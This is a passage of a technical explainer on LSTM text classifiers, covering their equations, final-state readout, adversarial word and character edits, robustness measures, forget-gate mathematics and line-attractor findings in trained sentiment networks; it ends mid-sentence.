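# LSTM text classifiers: how they work, how the last hidden state is read, and why small edits mislead them

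## How an LSTM text classifier is built

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news story. An LSTM text classifier does this with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each word to the next. In the basic design, the classifier computes the label only from the numbers that remain after the last word. These models can be accurate on ordinary text and still change their output when someone misspells one word or swaps it for a synonym. An edit has to pass through several parts of the model before it can change the label, and this section describes those parts in order.

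### From words to vectors

Before a classifier can label the review "The plot is thin but Okonedo is superb." as positive or negative, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units that the model treats as indivisible. Tokenization rules vary. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, treated each punctuation mark as a separate token and removed words that occurred only once in a dataset. With their punctuation rule and all letters in lowercase, the review has nine tokens.

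Each token then becomes an integer, its index in a vocabulary that the designer fixes before training, for instance the 10,000 commonest words of the training texts. Two entries of the vocabulary do not stand for any particular word. One is padding (index 0 in this example) and the other is the unknown token (index 1), which stands for every word the vocabulary lacks. With invented but typical numbers, the review looks like this:

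| Token | the | plot | is | thin | but | okonedo | is | superb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 2 | 112 | 7 | 1840 | 18 | 1 | 7 | 903 | 3 |

The actor's name is too rare to be on the list, so it gets index 1, like any other rare name. From this point on, the model has only the indices and not the spelling. If the reviewer had typed "supreb", the eighth index would also be 1, and the model could not distinguish the typo from the surname.

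Padding exists because computers process texts in batches, and a batch has to be a rectangular array. If the longest review in the batch has twelve tokens, this one gets three padding entries. This matters for a classifier that uses only the last state, because with the padding on the right and no precaution, the LSTM would keep updating for three steps after the full stop. The usual precaution is to pack the texts together with their true lengths. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents this option on *LSTM*, the reference page for its LSTM module.

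The embedding layer turns indices into vectors. It is a table E with one row per vocabulary entry, here 10,000 rows of 100 numbers. For each token, the layer copies out the matching row, x_t = E[w_t], where w_t is the index at position t. Both occurrences of "is" therefore enter the network as the same vector. The rows start as random numbers or as vectors pretrained on a large body of text, and training usually adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

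### The LSTM layer

The LSTM keeps two vectors as it goes along, each with 128 entries in this example. The cell state c_t is its internal memory. The hidden state h_t is what it outputs after token t. Both normally start at zero. At each token the layer computes:

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
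g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)    candidate value
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are the weights learned during training, and they are the same at every position in the text.

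The candidate value g_t is new content for the cell state, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The input gate sets how much of that content is added. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays. Despite its name, a value near 1 means "keep" and a value near 0 means "erase". The output gate sets how much of the updated cell state passes into the hidden state. Each gate is a vector, so the LSTM can keep one entry of the cell state while overwriting the next.

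Suppose one entry of the cell state has an old value of 0.8, and for that entry the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.6. The new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.42. If the output gate is 0.7, the matching entry of the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.28.

The hidden state feeds back into all four of the first equations, which is how word order affects the result. The second "is" in the review has the same embedding as the first, but the gates also depend on the preceding words, so the two occurrences change the memory differently. The starting values of the gates matter too. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) repeat the common advice to initialize the forget gate's bias between 1 and 2, so that the network does not discard information before it has learned what to discard. If the other inputs are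 zero, a bias of 1 starts the gate at about 0.73. By default, PyTorch draws every weight and bias from a narrow range around zero (plus or minus 0.09 for 128 hidden units), which starts the gate near 0.5.

### From the final state to a label

After nine tokens the LSTM has produced nine hidden states. The basic classifier discards the first eight and keeps h_T, the hidden state after the final token (T = 9). A fully connected layer, which is a matrix V and a bias vector d, turns its 128 numbers into one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how far the probability of the correct class y falls short of 1:

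```
s = V h_T + d
p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)
L = −log p_y
```

If the positive class scores 1.2 and the negative class −0.3, the probability of "positive" is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20 if the review is positive. With two classes, the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 1.5, so the loss is log(1 + e^−1.5).

Training lowers the average loss over many labelled texts. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change in response to a small change in each weight. It starts from the scores and works backwards through the LSTM one token at a time until it reaches the embeddings, which is why it is called "backpropagation through time". An optimizer then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the classifier reads only the last hidden state, the gradient enters the LSTM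 only at the final token.

The shapes of the matrices determine the model's size. Each of the four blocks inside the LSTM has a 128 × 100 matrix for the word, a 128 × 128 matrix for the previous hidden state, and 128 biases.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10,000 × 100 | 1,000,000 |
| LSTM | 4 × (128 × 100 + 128 × 128 + 128) | 117,248 |
| Output layer | 2 × 128 + 2 | 258 |
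| Total | | 1,117,506 |

In PyTorch, the LSTM has 117,760 parameters because the library stores two bias vectors per gate, where the standard definition needs one. According to a comment in PyTorch's source code, the second is there for compatibility with CuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines.

About nine tenths of the parameters are in the embedding table. The classifier uses the LSTM weights at every token, but it uses a row of the table only when that row's word occurs.

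### Where the design came from

Earlier recurrent networks passed their whole state through a weight matrix and a squashing function at every step, which made them hard to train on long sequences. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain why in *Long Short-Term Memory*, drawing on Hochreiter's 1991 analysis. As the error signal travels back through time, it is multiplied at each step by a weight and the slope of the squashing function. If the product of these two is above 1 in size, the signal can grow exponentially with the number of steps; if it is below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so along a chain of units with weights of 1, at most a millionth of the signal survives ten steps. Because of this vanishing-gradient problem, the network hardly learns from words far back in the text.

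The original LSTM has a memory unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing, so the error is multiplied by 1 at each step and passes back unchanged. "Long Short-Term Memory" calls this the "constant error carrousel". It does not work well by itself, because the same incoming weight would have to store a relevant input and also shut out the irrelevant ones that follow it, and the same outgoing weight would have to release the memory at some times and hold it back at others. The input and output gates were added to resolve these two conflicts. In artificial tasks, the resulting network could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

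The 1997 cell could only add to its memory, by the update c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) pointed out that the state can grow without limit, until the network breaks down, when the input is a continuous stream with no marked beginnings and ends. They added the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself. Forget gates were standard by 2015, when *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* noted that setting f_t to 1 at every time step gives the version without them.

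A review classifier starts every text from a zero state, so the original reason for the forget gate hardly applies to it. There is some evidence that the gate still helps. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard cell with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect, across 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better than the standard cell, and its most critical components were the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh applied to the cell state). Their tasks were speech recognition, handwriting recognition and polyphonic music, so the result applies to text classification only by analogy. Their standard cell also had "peephole" connections from the cell state to the gates, which the equations above and PyTorch's module leave out. A drawback of the forget gate is that the trace of an early word can fade as the text goes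 on.

Some machine translation systems also use the final hidden state as a summary of a text. One recurrent network reads a sentence into that state, and a second network writes the translation from it. Dai and Le adapted this design by training an LSTM to read a document and then reproduce it from the final state. They initialized a classifier with the resulting weights, and in most of their experiments the output layer predicted the label from the LSTM's output at the last step. They hypothesized that pretraining helps because the network can already memorize the text.

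Dai and Le tested mainly on the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 labelled film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with an average length of 241 words. An LSTM trained from scratch, with careful tuning, misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews. Pretraining reduced this to 7.24%, slightly below the best earlier result of 7.42%. They also tried attaching the label to every step, with a weight that rose from 0 to 1 over the text. This raised the IMDb error with pretraining to 9.17%, and on a set of newsgroup emails, without pretraining, it raised the error from 18.0% to 71.6%. The final state can therefore carry the sentiment of a fairly long review, at least when nobody has edited the review to mislead the classifier. Without pretraining, though, a larger hidden state or a longer backward pass made training break down.

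Lecturers present the same readout as the default. Stanford CS224N (2022) introduces the final hidden state as the "basic way" to encode a sentence for classification. LSTM classifiers are still taught. The January draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) keeps a chapter on recurrent networks and LSTMs, and Berkeley CS 288 (2026) lists the last hidden state beside mean and max pooling as ways to summarize a text for classification. *Natural Language Processing with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Androutsopoulos, 2025), from a course in Athens, covers text classification with recurrent networks, along with self-attention and max pooling.

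### Reading in both directions, and pooling

A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) consists of two LSTMs with separate weights, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. The model concatenates their states. Without pooling, it classifies from each LSTM's final state, which is at the last word for the forward LSTM and at the first word for the backward one. It is easy to select the wrong states in code. According to PyTorch's documentation, the last element of the output sequence combines the final forward state with the backward LSTM's first state, which is computed after reading only one word.

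Pooling replaces the final state with a combination of the states at all positions. Mean pooling averages them. Max pooling takes the largest value of each vector entry across all positions. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T, whose weights are a softmax over the products h_t · q, where q is a learned vector. All three connect the output layer directly to every position, and the training signal travels back along the same connections.

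### What counts as an adversarial edit

Let x be a text with correct label y, and write s_k(x) for the score that the classifier gives to class k. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

```
m(x) = s_y(x) − max_{k≠y} s_k(x)
```

A positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative one a wrong prediction. For the review above it is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5. Now let A(x) be the set of texts that count as permissible edits of x. An adversarial edit succeeds when the original prediction was correct and the edited one is wrong:

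```
m(x) > 0,  and  m(x′) < 0  for some x′ in A(x)
```

To fool the example classifier, then, an attacker has to find a permissible edit that lowers the margin by more than 1.5.

Most of the difficulty is in defining A(x), which should contain every small change after which a human reader would still give the label y. No program can list all of those changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) divides the requirement into four kinds of constraint: the edit should preserve the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original character by character, and not look as if someone had tampered with the text. Which of these apply depends on the purpose. Even an edit that preserves the meaning can change the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespearean English, for example, changing "why" to "wherefore"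 keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

Researchers therefore work with stand-ins for A(x) that a computer can check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines one for word replacements. Each position i has a set S(x, i) of allowed words, which includes the original word, and A(x) contains every text that picks one word from each set. If five of the nine tokens in the example review had eight substitutes each, A(x) would already contain 9^5 = 59,049 texts. For IMDb reviews, the median size of A(x) under the paper's rules is 10^31.

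They define the allowed words relative to the original text and let each position change only once. An earlier attack, by Alzantot and colleagues in 2018, looked up neighbours of the current, already altered text, so a word could drift in meaning through a series of small steps. Jia and colleagues checked how far such drift can go in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours in turn, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

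Attacks differ in the kind of edit they make, and a classifier that works on whole words handles the kinds quite differently:

- A character edit misspells a word in a way that a reader would easily correct. For the model, "superb" becomes "supreb", the token becomes the unknown token, and one embedding gives way to another that has nothing to do with it. (If the misspelling happens to be a word in the vocabulary, the model gets the embedding of that word.)
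- A word replacement puts in a synonym or near-synonym, such as "excellent" for "superb". The model gets a different row of the embedding table at that position, and the number of steps stays the same.
- An insertion adds material, such as "truly" before "superb" or an irrelevant sentence at the end. No existing embedding changes, but the LSTM takes extra steps, and all later words meet a different state. Removing a word has a similar effect with fewer steps.

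Some attacks combine these, and others paraphrase the whole sentence.

### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test texts that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. Robust accuracy, which Morris and colleagues call after-attack accuracy, is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. The last two have different denominators, which is easy to overlook when comparing papers. If clean accuracy is 88% and the attack success rate is 75%, robust accuracy is 0.88 × (1 − 0.75), or 22%.

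Robust accuracy in this sense is always relative to one attack, and an attack that fails may simply not have searched well enough. Jia and colleagues use the term for something stricter, the share of test texts on which the model is right for every edit in A(x). Worst-case accuracy is a clearer name for it. Nobody can compute it directly when A(x) has 10^31 members, but it is possible to trap it between two numbers. The result of any attack is an upper limit. A lower limit is the certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed edit changes the correct prediction:

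```
certified ≤ worst-case ≤ robust (after a given attack) ≤ clean
```

There can be a gap between the two limits. Jia and colleagues tested a normally trained BiLSTM with mean pooling on 1,000 IMDb reviews. Accuracy was 6.9% after a genetic algorithm searched for harmful word replacements, and their proof method certified 0.0%, so the model's worst-case accuracy is somewhere between those figures. The attack shows that this model is fragile. A certified accuracy of zero would not show that by itself, because the proof may be too loose to establish robustness that exists.

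Success rates depend on A(x) as much as on the model, so figures from different attacks are often not comparable. TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2019, had higher reported success rates than the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but it also accepted substitutes that were less similar to the original word. Its similarity threshold was 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the genetic search succeeded more often.

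## The mathematics of how one changed word reaches the output

Suppose someone replaces only the word at position t in a text. The input vector x_t becomes x_t + δ, where δ is the new embedding minus the old one. This change can spread through every later gate, cell state and hidden state to the margin. For small δ, calculus gives a good estimate of the total effect, and the LSTM equations split that estimate into parts that behave very differently.

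### From the embedding to the margin

The output layer is linear, so the margin depends on the final hidden state through a single vector. Let V_y be the row of V for the correct class, V_k the row for its strongest rival, and a = V_y − V_k. Then the margin and its approximate change are

```
m  = a · h_T + (d_y − d_k)
Δm ≈ a · (∂h_T/∂x_t) δ
```

The derivative ∂h_T/∂x_t is a matrix, 128 × 100 in the example model. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the embedding. The edit changes the embedding by δ, the LSTM turns δ into a change in h_T, and the output weights turn that into a change in the margin. Only the component of the change in h_T along a affects the margin, so a large change at right angles to a can leave the margin the same, while a much smaller change in the direction opposite to a can reverse the prediction.

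*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can compute such derivatives using backpropagation through time, taking them with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. One backward pass gives the margin's sensitivity to every word in the text.

The estimate becomes exact only as δ approaches zero. For a larger δ, the true change is δ times the average derivative along the straight line from the old embedding to the new one, and that average can differ a lot from the derivative at the starting point. An inserted word has no old embedding to subtract, so the method instead starts at the next word, using the difference the insertion makes to the cell state and hidden state.

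### The direct path and the gate paths

Write dc_j and dh_j for the small changes that the edit causes in the cell state and the hidden state after word j. Differentiating the LSTM equations gives, for every word after the edited one:

```
dc_j = f_j ⊙ dc_{j−1} + P_j dh_{j−1}
dh_j = o_j ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_j)) ⊙ dc_j + Q_j dh_{j−1}

P_j = diag(c_{j−1} ⊙ f_j ⊙ (1 − f_j)) U_f
    + diag(g_j ⊙ i_j ⊙ (1 − i_j)) U_i
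    + diag(i_j ⊙ (1 − g_j²)) U_g
Q_j = diag(tanh(c_j) ⊙ o_j ⊙ (1 − o_j)) U_o
```

Here diag(z) is the matrix with the entries of z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The direct path uses only the term f_j ⊙ dc_{j−1}. If the edit changes the cell state by Δc_t at its own position, the direct path delivers this much to the margin:

```
Δm (direct) ≈ a · [ o_T ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_T)) ⊙ f_T ⊙ … ⊙ f_{t+1} ⊙ Δc_t ]
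```

The direct path through the cell state from the edited word to the end of the text has no weight matrix, so the entries of the cell state do not mix along it. The change in each entry is multiplied by the product of that entry's later forget gates, which shrinks it.

The same product appears in an exact formula for the cell state. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, unrolled the update equation into a sum with one term per word:

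```
c_T = Σ_t (f_{t+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_T) ⊙ i_t ⊙ g_t
```

"Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks" uses the terms to score how much each word contributes to a prediction, then builds a crude classifier that only looks for high-scoring phrases. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, this classifier was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% when the scores left out the later forget gates, and to 65.0% when they came from ordinary gradients. On single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, accuracy was 77.4% without the later forget gates and 76.2% with them. This roughly fits the formula, since the product of the forget gates has little room to shrink in a short sentence.

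All other routes, the gate paths, go through dh_{j−1} and hence through the gates and candidate value of some later word. According to *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), an LSTM uses its gates to model interactions between its inputs. In "not good", for example, "not" can change what "good" adds to the cell only through the hidden state. Editing one word can therefore change the next word's contribution, even though that word and its embedding stay the same.

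Each passage through a gate path multiplies in one of the four recurrent weight matrices, U. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) derived this split for training gradients in *h-detach* and showed that the gate paths contribute a polynomial in the recurrent weights, whose degree grows with the number of steps. When the weights are large, this contribution is much larger than that of the direct path. They also tested the two routes separately on a task in which the network has to reproduce ten symbols after a delay. When they randomly blocked gradients through the cell state, training on a delay of 100 steps had not converged after 500 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas an ordinary LSTM usually needed about 150. When they instead blocked some of the gradients through the hidden state, the network learned a delay of 300 steps perfectly, while ordinary training reached about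 82% at best. The direct path therefore carries most of the long-range training signal, at least in that task. Their method changes only the backward pass, so an edit to the trained network's input still acts through both kinds of path.

### What survives the forget gates

If the forget gate for one entry of the cell state has the same value at every step, the product is a simple power. This is the share of a change that the direct path still carries after a given number of further words:

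| Further words | Forget gate 0.9 | Forget gate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 |

If the forget gate stays at 0.9, half of the change in the cell state is gone after seven words; at 0.99, this takes 69 words. To keep half of the change over the 241 words of an average IMDb review, the gate would have to average about 0.997, which requires a sigmoid input of about 5.8.

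Training therefore involves a tradeoff between preserving early evidence and limiting the effect of early edits. When the forget gates are low, both fade, and the final state depends mainly on the last few words, so an attacker needs to change only those. When the forget gates are high, both last. The product of the forget gates multiplies whatever is in the cell, with no term that would shrink a misleading contribution faster than a genuine one.

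High forget gates offer some protection against a single edit because they spread the decision over more words. If every word of a 241-word review adds the same amount to the cell, the last word accounts for 10% of the total when the gate is 0.9 and about 1.1% when it is 0.99. How much this helps depends on whether the evidence is spread across the review, and in many reviews two or three words provide most of it.

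### A worked example with one unit

Suppose an LSTM has one unit, so every vector is a single number, and the margin is 4h_T. The cell state is 0.5 before the last word, which is neutral and leaves it unchanged. The output gate is 0.9, so the margin is 4 × 0.9 × tanh(0.5) = 1.66. This is positive, so the prediction is correct.

Now someone replaces the neutral word with one that sets the forget gate to 0.7, the input gate to 0.8 and the candidate to −0.9. The output gate stays at 0.9.

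```
c_T = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = 0.35 − 0.72 = −0.37
m   = 4 × 0.9 × tanh(−0.37) = −1.27
```

Changing one word reversed the prediction and lowered the margin by 2.94. A linear estimate from the slope at c = 0.5 gives a drop of 2.46, which in this case is somewhat too small but not misleading.

Suppose the same contribution of −0.72 enters the cell 20 neutral words earlier, and the rest of the memory still comes to 0.5 at the end. With forget gates of 0.9, the contribution shrinks to −0.72 × 0.9^20, or about −0.09. The cell state is then 0.41 and the margin is 1.41, so the prediction doesn't change. With forget gates of 0.99, the contribution is still −0.59 and the margin is −0.32, so the prediction flips. It flips whenever the forget gates are above about 0.982.

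A word can also mislead the classifier without writing anything negative to the cell state, by driving the forget gate towards 0. If the last word sets the forget gate to 0.05 and the input gate to 0, the cell state falls from 0.5 to 0.025 and the margin from 1.66 to 0.09. This erases nearly all the evidence from the preceding text, so a small negative contribution can change the classification. Adding −0.09 to the cell state would give a margin of 1.40 if the memory were intact, but gives −0.23 after the erasure.

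The linear estimate fails badly for this kind of edit. Suppose the forget gate was at 0.99 before the replacement. The sigmoid is almost flat there, with slope f(1 − f) = 0.0099, so by the derivative, the cell state hardly depends on the gate's input. For the shift that takes the gate from 0.99 to 0.05, the linear estimate of the loss is 0.04, but the actual loss is 0.47, more than twelve times as much. A small gradient at a word means that tiny changes to its embedding are harmless, but replacing the word can still do harm because the jump to a different embedding may cross the steep part of the sigmoid.

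### Storing information against noise

The conflict between keeping information and resisting disturbance is older than the LSTM. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) required a recurrent system to store information for any length of time, keep irrelevant inputs from disturbing it, and learn suitable weights in reasonable time. In their very simple test task, a network reads a long sequence and must give its class at the end. The class depends only on the first few inputs, and the rest are random noise.

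A single neuron can do this, with the update x_t = tanh(w x_{t−1} + input). If w is greater than 1, the neuron has two stable resting states, one positive and one negative, and the sign of its state stores one bit. When w = 2, the resting states are at about ±0.96, and inputs smaller than about 0.53 in size cannot flip the sign, however many arrive. The sign is stable because tanh pulls the state back after every disturbance. Near a resting state, each step multiplies a deviation by about 0.17, so after ten steps less than a ten-millionth of it remains.

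That pull also makes training difficult. The factor of 0.17 is the derivative of one state with respect to the one before, so it shrinks disturbances in the forward pass and the error signal in the backward pass by the same amount. Bengio and colleagues proved this for a broad class of systems with a hyperbolic attractor, a set of states where all eigenvalues of the one-step derivative are below 1 in absolute value. While the system's state stays close enough to the attractor, bounded noise cannot dislodge it, but the derivative of the present state with respect to past states goes to zero over time. If the state is further out, small disturbances can grow exponentially and push it towards the wrong attractor. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, proposed adding units that work on slower time scales, so that some routes through the network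 multiply fewer of these derivatives.

How much of this carries over to an LSTM depends on how the LSTM stores its information. With a forget gate of exactly 1, the direct path is the constant error carrousel of the original LSTM, and the theorem does not apply to it. But nothing pulls the state back to a resting value, so disturbances stay in the cell and add up. With a forget gate below 1, the direct path has only one resting state, at zero, and everything in the cell decays towards it. A push of −0.02 at every word would have little effect on the single neuron with w = 2, however long it continued, but in the cell it accumulates towards −0.02/(1 − f), where f is the value of the forget gate. This limit is −0.2 for a gate of 0.9 and −2 for a gate of 0.99.

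An LSTM can also behave like that neuron if it uses its gate paths. Consider a unit whose input and output gates stay at 1, whose forget gate stays at 0.5, and whose hidden state feeds back into the candidate with a weight of 2. On the direct path alone, the memory would halve at every step. With the feedback, the unit rewrites its content at each step and can hold a cell state of 1.91 indefinitely, so a low forget gate does not prove that a unit forgets. Each step multiplies a small disturbance by 0.51. The 1994 theorem applies in full to this unit, which resists noise and has vanishing gradients.

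An LSTM is contractive if any two states move closer together whenever the network reads the same words from both. The effect of an edit then dies away exponentially over the words that follow. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives sufficient conditions for this, and *Rényi Divergence in General Hidden Markov Models* (2021) states them explicitly. Let F be the largest value that any forget gate takes. The absolute values of the recurrent weights into each unit's input gate must sum to less than 1 − F. The same limit applies to the output gate, and the limit for the forget gate is (1 − F)². If F is 0.9, the limits are 0.1 and 0.01; if F is 0.99, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. With 128 units and PyTorch's default starting values, the sum is typically about 5.7. An LSTM that breaks these conditions may still be stable, but meeting them makes a long memory very hard to achieve.

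*Stable Recurrent Models* found, somewhat unexpectedly, that networks held to such conditions still do well on a number of tasks. Control engineers are still refining related conditions. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) proves that a stack of LSTM layers is input-to-state stable if each layer meets a condition on its weights. Input-to-state stability limits how far bounded inputs can drive the state. A text classifier needs a stronger guarantee that limits the difference between two runs, one with the original word and one with its replacement. Contraction does limit that difference, but only for words with plenty of text after them, because the damping happens in later steps and an edit to the last word reaches the output layer before any can occur.

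### Many small changes at once

So far one word has done all the damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how changes that are individually negligible can add up. Take a linear score w · x with n inputs, and allow every input to change by at most ε. The worst choice moves each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m̄, the score changes by

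```
ε × m̄ × n
```

As the number of inputs n grows, the limit on the change to each one stays the same, but the total effect on the output keeps growing. The adversarial change is effective because all its small parts push the output in the same direction. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects mostly cancel.

In a text classifier the inputs are the entries of the word embeddings, 100 per word in the example model. Suppose the margin has an average sensitivity of 0.01 to each entry, and each entry can move by 0.01. Changing all 100 entries of one word can then shift the margin by 0.01. Doing the same to all 241 words of an average IMDb review can shift it by 2.41, more than enough to reverse a margin of 1.5. This assumes that the margin is equally sensitive to every position, which may not hold because of the forget gates. On the direct path with gates of 0.9,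 the total effect over the whole review is only ten times the effect at the last word. With gates of 0.99 it is 91 times. The effects of the review's original words accumulate by the same factors, but they usually cancel in part because some words raise the margin and others lower it, while an attacker can choose changes that all shift it in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues name LSTMs among the models deliberately designed to behave in very linear ways, because linear models are easier to optimize. They suspect such networks are too linear to resist adversarial changes, and they see a basic tension between ease of training and robustness. Bengio and colleagues had earlier found a similar tension in a neuron that was robust because it was nonlinear.

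The evidence in the 2014 paper comes from images, and later work on images has challenged its linear explanation. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient raised a network's error on handwritten digits to 89.4%, which supports the explanation. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where image networks stop being linear between an original image and its altered version. The two images lay in different linear regions, although the explanation predicts that they should share one, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. This refutes local linearity as a literal description of those networks. Many small coordinated changes can still add up to a large effect, since the slopes only have to keep roughly the same sign along the way.

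Linearity alone does not guarantee that a small change can reverse a prediction. For a linear classifier, the shortest change that does so has length |w · x| / ‖w‖, so a small change suffices only if the score is small relative to the length of the weight vector, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out. For one word of a text, the equivalent distance is roughly the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient at that word. On the direct path with forget gates of 0.9, this distance is 194 times greater for a word followed by 50 others than for an otherwise similar word at the end.

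### Real gates and real words

These equations don't fix the gate values. A trained network may keep some units' gates near 0.99 and others near 0.5, or close a gate only at certain words. The values also depend on the amount of training. Maini and colleagues concluded from measured gradients that the gates of a standard BiLSTM need many examples to learn. One has to measure a particular classifier to know whether it is closer to the 0.9 column of the table or the 0.99 column.

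The other unknown is δ. An attacker on images can move every pixel slightly in whichever direction does most harm, but an attacker on text has to pick an actual word. With 100 entries per embedding there are 2^100 combinations of signs, about 10^30, and the example vocabulary offers only 9,999 alternatives to any given word, so the worst direction will almost never lead to a real word. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the best of those 9,999 would have a little under 40% of the effect of a change of the same length in the worst direction, and the best of eight synonyms would have about 14%. In practice, training on sentiment tends to separate words along the directions that affect the margin, and it may leave two synonyms on different sides. Swapping a word also changes the input much more than a barely visible change to a pixel does, which can make up for a less harmful direction.

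## What trained networks compute as they read

Although the LSTM equations are complicated, researchers who analyzed trained sentiment classifiers found that the networks keep something close to a running total as they read a review. Each word adds an amount that depends on its sentiment.

### Finding the states that hardly move

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network to label texts as positive or negative: the LSTM, two simpler gated designs (the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, and the update gate RNN), and the "vanilla" network, which has no gates. They trained each kind on IMDb reviews, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and analysed the most accurate network for each pairing of network type and dataset.

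Plots of individual units over time revealed very little, so the next step was to examine the whole state. When the trained LSTM processed 1,000 Yelp test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states. Before training, the variance was spread over many more directions.

The next step was to search for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged. Write F(h, x) for the complete update at one word, where x is the word's embedding and h is the network's state (for an LSTM, the cell state and hidden state together). The search feeds in a vector of zeros instead of a word and looks for states that make this quantity as small as possible:

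```
q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²
```

N is the number of entries in h. The weights stay fixed, and only h varies. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the search from states typical of real reviews and accepted any result with q below 10^−8. They found about 500 such points for each architecture. The input was a zero vector, which was very close to the average embedding, and using the average instead did not change the results.

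Near a fixed point h*, a small displacement Δh follows a linear rule:

```
Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t
```

J_rec and J_inp are the matrices of derivatives of F with respect to the state and the embedding, respectively. J_rec includes the direct path and all the gate paths. Its eigenvalues determine how long a displacement lasts. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ^k after k steps, just as with a constant forget gate. The time constant τ = 1/|ln |λ|| is the number of tokens after which a shrinking displacement falls to about 37% of its original size.

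### A running total

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the fixed points lay along a single curve that was close to a straight line. At each of them, nearly all the eigenvalues were small enough for displacements to die out quickly, and one was almost exactly 1. Its time constant was on the order of 1,000 tokens. The next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest were shorter. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the differences are large by the end of a text. The last row of this table is an illustrative value for the fast directions:

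| Time constant | Eigenvalue | Left after 10 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 100 tokens | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 5 tokens | 0.819 | 0.14 | less than 10^−15 |

The slowest direction pointed along the line of fixed points, which pointed the same way as the output weights. A push along the line therefore stays in the state and changes the score, while a push in most other directions disappears after a few words. This arrangement is called a line attractor. States move towards the line and, once on it, stay roughly where they are. The eigenvalue of 0.999 includes any effect the gate paths have on preserving the content, so it is not a measurement of a forget gate.

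Maheswaranathan and colleagues then used J_inp to calculate how far individual words push the state. Words like "amazing" pushed it towards the positive end of the line and words like "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words hardly moved it. The pattern was much the same at every fixed point, so a word has roughly the same effect whether the review has been favourable or unfavourable up to then. With v(w) for the contribution of word w, positive if it favours the correct class, and m_0 for the margin at the starting state, the margin after the last word is approximately a sum:

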